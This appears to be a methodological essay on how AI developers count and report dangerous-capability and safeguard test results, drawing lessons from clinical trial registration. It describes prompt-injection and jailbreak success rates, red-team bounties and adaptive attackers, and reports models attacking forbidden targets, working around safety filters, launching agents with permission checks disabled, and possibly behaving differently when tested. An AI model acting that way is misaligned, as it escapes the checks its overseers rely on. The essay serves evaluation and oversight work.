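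If every reasonable rule for counting refusals and cheats puts the model on the same side of the threshold, the choice of rule doesn't affect the conclusion. Otherwise, the evaluator should count these attempts against the claim being made: as failures if the claim is that the model has a dangerous capability, and as successes if the claim is that it lacks the capability. Counting them as successes gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of more than 270 hours, which is too unreliable to use. When the result depends this much on the doubtful attempts, the evaluator should report that the test was inconclusive and repair it or find other evidence.

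When an unforeseen fault affects some attempts, the safest course is to keep them in the main score, publish a second score without them, and explain when and how the fault was found. If it is found after publication, a dated correction lets readers see what changed. OpenAI issued one 19 days after releasing Astra's system card, revising the model's scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench because of a configuration error.

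## How many attacks a safeguard test allows

Developers often describe a safeguard by the share of attacks it stops. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect prompt injection attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. These attacks hide hostile instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

A safeguard that blocks 99.79% of attacks still lets about 1 in 480 through. If each attack independently had that chance of working, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once 19% of the time, compared with 98% at the earlier rate. With 1,000 tries, the attacker would succeed at least once 88% of the time even against the better safeguard.

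An attack can also succeed when the refusal rate per request is high. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an automated attacker that can call the model up to 400 times in one attempt. If the safeguards block 390 of 400 calls and the other 10 are enough to finish the task, the attack succeeds despite a refusal rate of 97.5%.

### Attack success and defender success

The attack success rate per attack is the share of single attacks that work. The attack success rate within k attacks is the share of targets on which at least one of k attacks works, which is pass@k with a successful attack counted as a pass. Defender success at a budget of k attacks is the share of targets on which the safeguard withstands all k, or one minus the attack success rate within k.

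Gray Swan tested Astra, with safeguards on, against 1,810 prompt injection attacks chosen from Gray Swan's public competitions. OpenAI reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, not the share of attacks that worked. If all the scenarios were equally hard to attack, it would imply a success rate of about 0.6% per attack.

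OpenAI used the defender's measure for its multi-turn tests, in which an automated attacker converses with the model and adjusts to its answers. It plots defender success against the number of attacks, and Astra did better than earlier models. The improvement is more convincing because OpenAI had kept these attackers out of Astra's training. The test covered only the model, without the filters that protect the released product.

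Anthropic published results for several Claude models on a nearly identical Gray Swan benchmark, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios:

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

These figures date from September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgraded model in November.

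Fable 5.1's 1.0% is not strictly comparable with Astra's 8.5%, because the two models had different protections. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 without its special defences against prompt injection but with the general misuse filters on, which sent 23% of the attempts to an older Claude model. The missing defences are unlikely to explain Fable 5.1's lower rate, since leaving them out should make it look weaker.

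The Fable 5.1 results rest on five successes in 7,124 attempts, so the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate per attempt is wide, from about 0.02% to 0.16%. The rate also varied by setting. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface, 0.3% of the time in coding tasks and never in other tool use. The average therefore understates the risk from attackers who can choose the setting, because they will choose the graphical interface.

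The two attack success rates can rank models differently. Anthropic reported another test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios. It succeeded twice against Fable 5.1, in two scenarios, and five times against Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 had the lower success rate per attempt (0.07% against 0.18%), but Opus 5 had fewer scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded (1 of 14 against 2). These numbers are too small to show which model is safer.

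A test limited to 15 attempts per target measures how well a target withstands repeated attacks, but not how many victims a mass attack would claim. An attacker who sends a malicious email to a thousand inboxes needs only one try at each. If the email hijacks 1 in 1,000 of the agents that read it, the attacker can expect one victim.

### Why old attacks stop being informative

Some robustness tests replay a fixed set of attacks, while others let the attacker adapt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports how the final version of the model's cyber safeguards held up against two outside testers before release. One tried 30 public jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), and the model complied with none of the harmful requests. The other, AISI, took only a few hours to develop a new jailbreak that drew answers to individual questions about offensive hacking. The perfect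 score on public jailbreaks was accurate, but it was a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would find.

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful over time, partly because developers fix the weaknesses it exposes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new filter in Fable 5 blocks "in over 99% of cases" a jailbreak technique that had prompted the US government to impose export controls. This figure measures how well Anthropic fixed a known problem, but attackers will look for others.

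Fixed sets also tend to exaggerate how robust newer models are compared with older ones. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each falls to a different 10% of all possible attacks. If a tester collects only attacks that beat the first model, that model will stop none of them. The second will stop 90% if the weaknesses are unrelated, although it is no safer. OpenAI acknowledges that its older models have low refusal rates on its fixed set because the attacks were meant to beat earlier models. Half of the attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which helps to show that Astra did more than learn its training examples but does not remove the bias against older models. Anthropic deals with the same problem on Gray Swan's benchmark by leaving out models that contestants had targeted in the competitions.

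A safeguard test eventually reaches the point where nearly every new model passes it, and it can then no longer show which model is safer. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which introduces an automated attacker, reports that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

A better attacker can change the results completely. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood every prompt injection attack in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts. For its September models, Anthropic reported results from two versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Each version made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table gives the results with reasoning on and the special defences against prompt injection off.

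| Model | Older attacker: attempts | Older attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. Even with the special defences on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios, although only 12.8% of its attempts worked.

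Fable 5.1's misuse filters passed many requests to the older Opus 4.8. The stronger attacker succeeded only through that fallback model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. The result therefore reflects the product a customer would use, but is much weaker evidence about Fable 5.1 on its own.

Adaptive tests can also exaggerate the danger. Gray Swan had trained both versions of Shade on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, and Anthropic considers the stronger version far more favourable to attackers than real conditions. Its success rates are therefore stress-test results and do not predict how often real attacks would succeed. Fixed sets of attacks remain useful for checking that an update has not reopened an old weakness, and OpenAI uses them partly for this. Claims about how a safeguard will fare against new attacks require tests with an adaptive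 attacker, and the report should give that attacker's version and date.

### What 100,000 failed attempts show

A bug bounty invites outsiders to attack a safeguard and rewards those who succeed. For the release of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that participants in a public bounty had made about 100,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most or all harmful hacking tasks. They did find two jailbreaks that worked on specific, simpler tasks.

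Participants in the public bounty attacked Claude Opus 4.8, whose safeguards were similar but not identical to Fable 5's. A separate private bounty for Fable 5 had received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

The 100,000 attempts are not a random sample of what future attackers will do. If they were, the zero-success calculation would put the chance of finding a universal jailbreak below about 1 in 33,000 per attempt. Anthropic estimates that the attempts represent roughly 1,000 hours of work, or 36 seconds each. A hundred variations on one idea by the same person provide much less evidence than a hundred different ideas, and a beginner's failure is weak evidence of how an expert would do.

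Suppose skilled attackers need an average of 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, with the same chance of success in every hour, and other participants never find one. If skilled attackers contributed only 10 of the bounty's 1,000 hours, the bounty's participants would find no universal jailbreak about 90% of the time. But a skilled team working for 200 hours would find one about 86% of the time.

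The bounty is reasonable evidence that people with limited time and the same access will rarely find a universal jailbreak. The smaller expert tests are better evidence about well-resourced attackers. After its first few hours, AISI spent about two more days extending its jailbreak, which then sometimes worked for several steps of a malicious task, but AISI could not yet reliably get the model to complete a long task. Trajectory Labs, a security firm, got Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser.

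### Access, time and the definition of a breach

To interpret human red-teaming results, readers need to know what the testers could do. Bounty participants could not use the API, the interface that lets customers' software use a model, so they could not run highly automated attacks. They also could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Many real attackers would face neither restriction.

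The report should separate expert hours from total hours and say which version of the safeguards each group attacked. Trajectory Labs developed its Firefox attack on an earlier version, then needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. An attacker starting from nothing would therefore need more than five days, but one who learned the method from someone else could need less.

The stopping rule matters because testers stop for different reasons. AISI's findings were interim results from a compressed testing period, and it was still working when Fable 5 came out, so the absence of a complete jailbreak at that point partly reflects the release date. In a bounty that pays only for success, skilled participants may give up and work on something easier. Anthropic moved its private bounty to hourly pay partly to keep them engaged. A report should say whether testing ended at a fixed time,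 after a success or because people lost interest, and how long the first serious breach took, if there was one.

The definition of a serious breach can change the result even more. Trajectory Labs later spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was permitted defensive work and that in the other ten, the testers had made only requests its policy allows. Four of those ten ended in a working exploit, but only with help from a second, less capable model.

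The number of breaches is therefore 11 by the testers' initial count, 4 if any working exploit counts, and 0 if Fable 5.1 has to produce the exploit alone. A real attacker can use two models, so the strictest definition leaves out a relevant risk. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do comparable work without Fable 5.1. If so, the four exploits are weak evidence that Fable 5.1 adds danger. An evaluator could test Anthropic's expectation by giving the weaker model the same tasks and the same amount of human help.

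Anthropic rates jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easily attackers can obtain them. It has found no "critical" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but that does not rule out less severe ones. The company also disputed a researcher's public claim to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. That may be right, but a developer benefits from reaching that conclusion. Such judgments would be easier to trust if an outside reviewer made them using a written definition of a serious breach.

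### Misconduct too rare to see in testing

A model's own misconduct raises a similar problem, because a widely used model has many chances to misbehave. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in an OpenAI test that placed forbidden targets near very hard hacking problems. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on those targets in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary, since the test covered only two planted targets in an unusual situation.

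To cover more ordinary work, OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misconduct. It still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

A model that completed 54,000 independent test tasks without misbehaving could still misbehave often after release. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be about 1 in 18,000, so it could misbehave up to 55 times a day if it handled a million similar tasks daily.

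While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's underlying model occasionally worked around safety filters or broken permission controls, and very rarely started other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions. Ten million completions could still include nearly 1,000 such cases, plus any the monitoring missed.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to forecast such failures. For each test prompt, they estimated the chance that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour, instead of only recording whether it did. They found that the highest of these chances grows predictably with the number of prompts, which let them forecast behaviour for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

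Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the trend continues, the riskiest of a million prompts will have a chance of about 1 in 10. Trying each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly not have produced the behaviour.

Evaluators can sometimes measure such small chances directly, because a language model assigns a probability to every reply it could give. This is harder for long tasks, where many sequences of actions amount to the same misconduct. The forecast also depends on the test prompts resembling real use, which is more likely when evaluators simulate deployment with real tasks, as OpenAI did.

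A forecast can still fail if the model behaves differently during tests. Anthropic checks whether its models can intentionally take an action at a very low rate. A model with that ability could choose to misbehave only when it saw signs of real use, and test prompts without those signs would not reveal the true rate, however many were run.

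## What clinical trial registration does and does not fix

Medical researchers faced selective reporting long before AI evaluators did. A drug trial may record deaths, hospital stays, pain and blood pressure, each at several dates. Under the usual standard of statistical significance, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one outcome and the same chance of appearing to do harm. If the trial measures 12 unrelated outcomes, the drug has a 26% chance of showing a significant benefit on at least one. Researchers who pick their main outcome after seeing the results can publish that one and play down the rest.

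Records at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) show how much this can matter. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use to support a drug's approval, say in advance how it will analyse the data, and later hand over the raw data. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the articles in medical journals.

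| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The published articles presented 48 of 51 trials (94%) as positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials, published or not, to be positive. Leaving out the unpublished trials would have raised the share to 73% by itself. The rise from 73% to 94% came from 11 articles that presented an unfavourable trial as a success. Nine of them omitted the planned main result, and two gave more prominence to a more favourable result.

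The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files, where the average gap between drug and placebo was 0.31 standard deviations rather than 0.41. By the FDA's figures, the published trials averaged 0.37, so about 0.06 of the exaggeration came from leaving out the unpublished trials and 0.04 from how articles reported the published ones. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

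### What a trial plan has to settle

Registering a trial means entering its main features in a public database, ideally before the first patient joins. The entry names the primary outcome, the result by which readers should mainly judge the trial. All other planned results are secondary outcomes.

Registering only a short name for an outcome leaves researchers a lot of freedom to choose the details later. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) describes a trial whose registered outcome was sharpness of vision at six months, but whose article reported how many people had become short-sighted within three years. To prevent such changes, the checklist for trial plans in *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) asks for four details of each outcome: what the researchers will measure, in what form they will analyse it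 (such as the change since the start), how they will combine the patients' results, and when they will measure it. An AI evaluator who promised only to report "performance on CyScenarioBench" could still wait until after the test to choose between Astra's 9 of 10 and its 59%, because the promise does not say how to combine the attempts.

A statistical analysis plan sets out the calculations, including which patients to count and how to handle missing data. But researchers can describe a calculation precisely and still be unclear about the question it answers. In its international guideline E9(R1), *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), ICH therefore asks them to define an estimand, the exact effect they want to estimate. According to *Current developments of the estimand concept*, an estimand has five parts: the treatments, the patients, the measurement,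 the way of summarising it across patients, and a strategy for "intercurrent events".

An intercurrent event happens after treatment starts and either changes what a measurement means or prevents it altogether. *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* gives the example of a pain trial in which some patients take extra painkillers against the rules. A model's refusal to answer a test question poses a similar problem. The guideline offers five strategies, of which three carry over easily:

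| Strategy | Patient takes an extra painkiller | Model refuses a question |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the pain score as recorded | Mark the reply as given, with no credit |
| Composite | Assign the worst pain score | Count the refusal as a failure |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the pain score without the extra drug | Estimate the answer without the refusal, for example by testing a helpful-only model |

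For refusals, the treatment-policy and composite strategies give the same score, while the hypothetical strategy estimates how the model would have scored if it had not refused. Astra's 63% on tacit laboratory knowledge, with refusals counted as failures, describes what a user would get by asking the tested version of the model directly. The hypothetical score describes what an attacker who can get past the refusals would get. Evaluators who wrote down the estimand before the test would have to decide which of the two they want to measure.

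Intention-to-treat analysis, which corresponds to the treatment-policy strategy, keeps every patient in the group to which the trial assigned them, even if they stop taking the drug. Suppose 100 patients receive a useless drug and 50 recover, the same rate as in the placebo group. The 20 frailest patients stop taking it because of side effects, and only 4 of them recover. If the researchers exclude those 20, the recovery rate rises to 46 of 80, or 58%, and the drug appears to work. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* describes analysing only the patients who followed the plan as a known source of bias.

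Researchers also need rules for checking results while a trial is still running. If they test a useless drug at five equally spaced points and stop at the first significant difference, they will find one about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Requiring stronger evidence at each check brings the total back to 5%. Chan and colleagues ask trial plans to state who will see the interim results and who will decide whether to stop. An AI evaluator who checks the score after every batch of attempts, and stops as soon as it falls below a threshold, also gets extra chances to find a low score by luck.

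### How registration became a requirement

Two large public registries, ClinicalTrials.gov in the US and the ISRCTN Registry in the UK, opened in 2000. In 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring trials to be registered before the first patient joined, as a condition of publication. Many researchers need journal articles for their careers, so they had a strong reason to register.

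A registered trial's results could still go unpublished. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, a 2007 US law, addressed this by requiring trials to report their results, which made missing results easier to find even when no journal article appeared.

The current guidelines for trials are SPIRIT 2025, which lists 34 items for the plan, and the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which lists 30 for the final report. Researchers may change a trial after it starts, but under CONSORT they should report important changes with reasons, including any outcomes or analyses they had not planned. Because these guidelines are not laws, they depend on journals, funders and ethics committees to apply them.

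### Whether registration changed the results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. All the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

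Selective reporting could explain much of the fall. Seven of the earlier articles did not name a primary outcome. Among the 25 later trials, 12 found significant benefits on other heart-related outcomes, so researchers could have reported almost half of the trials as successes if they had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards. That is not far below the earlier success rate of 57%.

But because registration began for all the trials at once, the comparison cannot separate its effect from other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left less room for new treatments to help. The institute was also more closely involved in designing and running the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin consider several such explanations and say their study cannot establish a cause.

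Of the 25 later trials, 18 received their first funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Researchers could register those 18 before publication but probably not before the trials began, so registration can't have committed them to particular outcomes from the start. It may still have discouraged them from switching outcomes at the end.

The later trials also had harder targets. About half of the earlier ones measured something like blood pressure or artery width, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This explains only part of the change, because the share of trials finding a benefit also fell among those that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 7 of the 14 earlier trials in that group found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

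The antidepressant research gives a more direct comparison, because the FDA's files show the results each article should have reported. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 paper by examining 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the trials without a positive result, up from 11% for the older drugs in the 2008 paper. The articles exaggerated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10.

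Turner and colleagues' list of the newer trials also suggests that registration makes it hard for a trial to go unpublished, but does not ensure that the article reports the planned result. All 22 trials with a registry number appeared in a journal in some form, while six of the eight without one did not. Those six may have been older, so registration need not be the reason. Two of the registered trials had a negative result according to the FDA but a significant one according to the journal.

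### Registration without enforcement

The editors' 2005 rule did not bring full compliance. Of 323 trials in three fields of medicine published in leading journals around 2008, only 147 had registered a clear primary outcome before the trial ended. In 46 of these, the article and the registry disagreed. It was possible to tell which kind of result the change favoured in 23 of the 46, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant one.

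Even journals that required prospective registration published many trials that had registered late or not at all. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* examined five psychiatry journals with this rule. Of 181 trials subject to the rule, 21 had not registered and 61 had registered late, half of those by a year or more.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 with each trial's original plan or registry entry. All five journals endorsed CONSORT. The researchers accepted any change openly declared in the article, but still found undeclared discrepancies in 58 trials. On average, each article contained more than five undeclared new outcomes.

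Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. The *New England Journal* told the researchers that it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report.

These figures measure how often articles departed from their plans, but not how often the changes misled readers. About 80% of the planned primary outcomes appeared somewhere in the articles, and many discrepancies concerned secondary outcomes. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 27 of 28 primary outcomes were reported correctly, compared with fewer than half of the secondary ones. Goldacre and colleagues also did not examine whether the changes favoured the drug.

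COMPare shows that a public plan has little effect if nobody compares it with the report, or if the people who receive the comparison can ignore it. Checking each trial took one to seven hours, far less work than running one. The COMPare team also followed its own rule by stating which two of its outcomes it had added after writing its plan.

*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies* combined 70 articles that had checked primary outcomes and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies contained at least one discrepancy, with no clear trend over time. Many of the articles did not say whether the researchers had disclosed their changes. In an experiment the paper mentions, journals sent peer reviewers the registration details, but this did not reduce discrepancies. Giving people the plan may therefore not be enough unless someone is assigned to check the paper against it.

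Registries at least keep a dated record of changes. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* examined 51 trials that had substantially changed their registered outcomes. Only one recorded the change while it was still recruiting patients. The others did so after collecting the data for the primary outcome or after publication, and 90% of the 51 did not disclose the change in either the registry or the article.

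An outsider who wanted to repeat any of this work on AI evaluations would usually have nothing to compare with the system card, because the developer holds the plan, the records of the attempts and the final report. A drug trial also leaves evidence with hospitals, ethics committees and patients, but an AI developer can run a test overnight, look at the score and then register the plan. The date on a plan therefore proves little unless someone else can confirm when testing began.

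### When the sponsor hopes to find nothing

Carro and colleagues compare AI developers with drug companies, which have an incentive to report that their products work. The comparison suits the benchmark scores that developers use in advertising, but on a dangerous-capability test, a developer may hope that the model fails. Such a test is more like a non-inferiority trial, which is designed to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin.

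In most drug trials, careless work hurts the sponsor. Suppose an antibiotic cures 80% of patients with a bacterial infection, while 50% would recover without treatment. If three-quarters of the patients in the trial actually have a virus, which the drug does not affect, the measured benefit shrinks from 30 percentage points to 7.5, and the trial may fail to detect it. The sponsor therefore has a good reason to diagnose patients properly.

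In a non-inferiority trial, the same mistake helps the sponsor. Suppose the sponsor compares a useless new drug with the good antibiotic and sets a margin of 10 points. With accurate diagnosis, the new drug falls 30 points short. With the careless diagnosis, it falls only 7.5 points short, and the sponsor of a large enough trial will conclude that it is not inferior.

The international guideline ICH E10, which the FDA issued in the US, calls the missing property assay sensitivity, meaning a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If two drugs look equally good in a trial, both may have worked or neither may have. The guideline applies the same reasoning to safety. If a trial finds no difference in side effects between a drug and a placebo, readers need to know whether the trial could have detected one.

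Sponsors of non-inferiority trials usually get the result they want. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 15 of 17 very large non-inferiority trials succeeded. Of all 120 very large trials in the study, only 33 significantly favoured the new treatment on the primary outcome. Companies tend to choose the non-inferiority design when they already expect two treatments to be similar, so the high success rate isn't evidence of careless work. But the rate would also be high if many of the trials could not detect a difference.

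Registration does not fix weak elicitation, which has the same effect on a capability test as careless diagnosis has on a non-inferiority trial. A developer could register a test with a basic harness and ten attempts per task, follow the plan exactly, publish every result, and still not know what a competent attacker could get from the model.

Intention-to-treat analysis is also less cautious in safety evaluations, because it protects against exaggerated benefits but can hide harm. If a drug damages the liver of 10% of patients who complete the course, and half the patients stop before that can happen, the measured rate of damage is only 5%. Similarly, if a model would solve 40% of a set of tasks but outages end half of its attempts at random, counting those attempts as failures lowers its score to 20%. That score fairly describes how the faulty system performed but underestimates what the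 model can do.

E10 warns about unfair comparisons that have close parallels in AI. A drug may look weak because the researchers gave too low a dose, just as a new model may look weak in a harness that suits its predecessor. If many patients in a trial have already failed to respond to the old drug, the comparison favours the new one. A set of attacks chosen because they beat older models favours newer models for the same reason.

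### Positive controls for AI models

Researchers can check whether a drug trial is able to detect an effective treatment (its assay sensitivity) by including a positive control, a treatment they already know works. If neither the new drug nor the established one does better than a placebo, the trial has probably failed, and its result provides little evidence about the new drug. The new drug's failure is much more informative if the established drug works as expected.

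The simplest equivalent for AI is an older model that has already succeeded at the same tasks. Suppose it normally solves a task in 60% of attempts. If it now fails ten times in a row, something is almost certainly wrong with the set-up, since this would happen by chance only about once in 10,000 tests. The evaluator should compare success rates instead of looking for a single success. A fault that halved the older model's rate to 30% would still leave it a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

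Evaluators should test the older model at the same time as the new one, under the same conditions. E10 raises serious concerns about comparing patients with an earlier group from another study, because other differences between the groups can affect the result. Comparing a new model with an older model's published score has the same weakness if that score came from a different harness or budget.

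A later success can sometimes serve as a positive control for earlier failures. If GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models had the same set-up on AISI's Zero Energy network, the Astra models' successes show that the test could detect the ability to take over the network. Sol's failures are then stronger evidence that it lacked that ability in the configuration AISI used.

Running an older model as a control mainly checks the tasks and the equipment. It cannot show that the evaluator has found the best way to use the new model, which may need a different prompt or stop early for different reasons. Using a human expert or a scripted solution to complete the tasks has the same limitation.

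An evaluator could test the elicitation by hiding a known ability and seeing whether testers can recover it. One team trains a copy of the model to perform badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. A second team, which does not know the phrase, tries to restore the performance with its usual methods. If the second team cannot do so, then its failure to find a dangerous ability in the original model is weak evidence that there is none. Success would be less conclusive, because an ability hidden on purpose by people may be easier to recover than one that a model conceals or that nobody has learned to draw out.

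Planted faults could also show how well a red team finds weaknesses in safeguards. Suppose a developer plants ten weaknesses in a copy of its safeguards and the red team finds three. The team would miss a real weakness that is equally hard to find about 70% of the time, so a report of no serious breaches should give the developer little reassurance. The planted weaknesses have to be realistic, and the team must not know where they are. To check a test of a model's conduct, the developer could include a model trained to misbehave and see whether the test catches it.

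E10 also recommends combining an active control with a placebo where possible. The AI equivalent of a placebo is a model too weak to do the task legitimately. If it succeeds, the test probably contains a shortcut or a leaked answer. Adding a capable older model as the active control can reveal the opposite fault, a test that fails models able to do the task. Running both models costs much less than adding two groups of patients to a drug trial.

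### Unexpected harms and unexpected successes

A trial plan limits which benefits researchers can claim, but it does not let them ignore harms. Sponsors must report serious unexpected harms whether or not they planned to measure them. Hopewell and colleagues added an item to CONSORT on how researchers assessed harms "and other unintended effects".

In two of the later heart trials, ACCORD-Diabetes and WAVE, Kaplan and Irvin found no significant effect on the primary outcome but a significant increase in deaths. A reader who looked only at the primary outcome would have concluded that the treatments made no difference.

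There is a good case for treating a model's surprising dangerous success the same way. When a model finds and uses a previously unknown flaw, as Astra did, the developer should promptly report this to the people who decide on safeguards, even if the plan did not cover unknown flaws.

A surprising success in an AI evaluation can be stronger evidence than a surprising harm in a drug trial. Some patients in any large trial will have heart attacks, so researchers need a comparison group to tell whether the drug is responsible. A model is very unlikely to break into a well-secured network by luck. But lucky answers are common on a multiple-choice test, so a high score on one small group of questions may mean nothing.

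Evaluators can report a success without raising the model's risk rating, which addresses the objection that testers who examine thousands of attempts will always find something alarming. Before raising the rating, they can check for cheating and faults in the target, then test whether the model can succeed again from a fresh start. The repeat attempts alone give a fairer estimate of how often the model succeeds. Even if they all fail, one confirmed success still shows that the model can do the task.

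When a drug unexpectedly helps one group of patients, researchers should confirm the benefit in a new trial before relying on it. Likewise, when a model does unexpectedly badly on one part of a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer should run a new test before citing the result as evidence of safety.

Reporting every surprise could discourage developers from looking for them. A company that expects an alarming discovery to delay its release might keep testers to the planned tasks. The plan should therefore reserve some time for open-ended testing, and the report should include how much of that time the testers used.

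## What recent system cards report

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days later. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic used Mythos to measure what the model could do. The two companies looked for mostly the same dangers, sometimes with the same tests, but made different choices about which attempts to count.

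The table compares six tests from the two cards. A dash means that the company's description of the test does not give the information.

| Test | Version tested | Attempts | Counting rule | Budget | Threshold | History of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (OpenAI) | Astra | 5 per flaw | Pool progress over all 5 | — | — | Changed since the previous card |
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Astra | 4 per challenge | pass@1 and pass@4 | — | — | New test |
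| SHP2 protein test (OpenAI) | Ordinary and helpful-only | — | Take the higher of the two versions' scores | — | 0.60 | New test, preliminary threshold |
| DNA screening (Anthropic) | Possibly an earlier helpful-only snapshot | — | Count pathogens that meet all 5 criteria | — | 10 of 10 on at least one method | Test used in earlier cards |
| RNA design (Anthropic) | Final snapshot | 8 | Take the mean | 2 hours of tool use, 1 million tokens | 75th percentile of human participants, then the best human | Old measures kept, new ones added |
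| ExploitBench (Anthropic) | Mythos 5.1, safeguards off | 5 per flaw in each of 2 set-ups | Three measures, one of which pools 3 attempts | 300 turns | — | — |

Neither company cites a dated plan for any of these tests. The best substitute is an older card with the same rule, because the company wrote that card before it had the new model's scores. SRE-Bench and SHP2 are new to OpenAI's card, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI chose the rule before or after seeing Astra's scores.

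### Different rules in the same card

ExploitBench is a test built on 41 past flaws in Chrome. Each flaw has 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code on the target. OpenAI lets the model make five attempts at each flaw and counts every milestone that any attempt reaches. If one attempt reaches six milestones and another reaches four of those plus two others, the model gets 8 out of 16, although each attempt reached only six. If any attempt runs the attacker's code, the model gets all 16.

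Astra scored 100%, so it ran its own code at least once on every flaw. This score is a poor measure of its reliability, because if all the flaws were equally hard, a model that succeeded in 56% of single attempts would have an even chance of a perfect score.

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI counts a challenge as solved only if the model meets all six of the challenge's objectives. At pass@4, Astra solved 99.2% of the 262 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. OpenAI also reports pass@1, so readers can see how much the extra attempts raise the score.

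OpenAI describes its pass@4 figure as "the maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials". Taken literally, that could mean the score of the best of four runs, rather than the share of challenges solved in at least one of four attempts, which is the usual meaning of pass@4. A model with an 80% chance of solving each challenge would have a pass@4 of 99.8%, but the best of its four runs would score only about 83%. OpenAI probably calculated pass@4 in the usual way, given the label, but the card does not specify the calculation.

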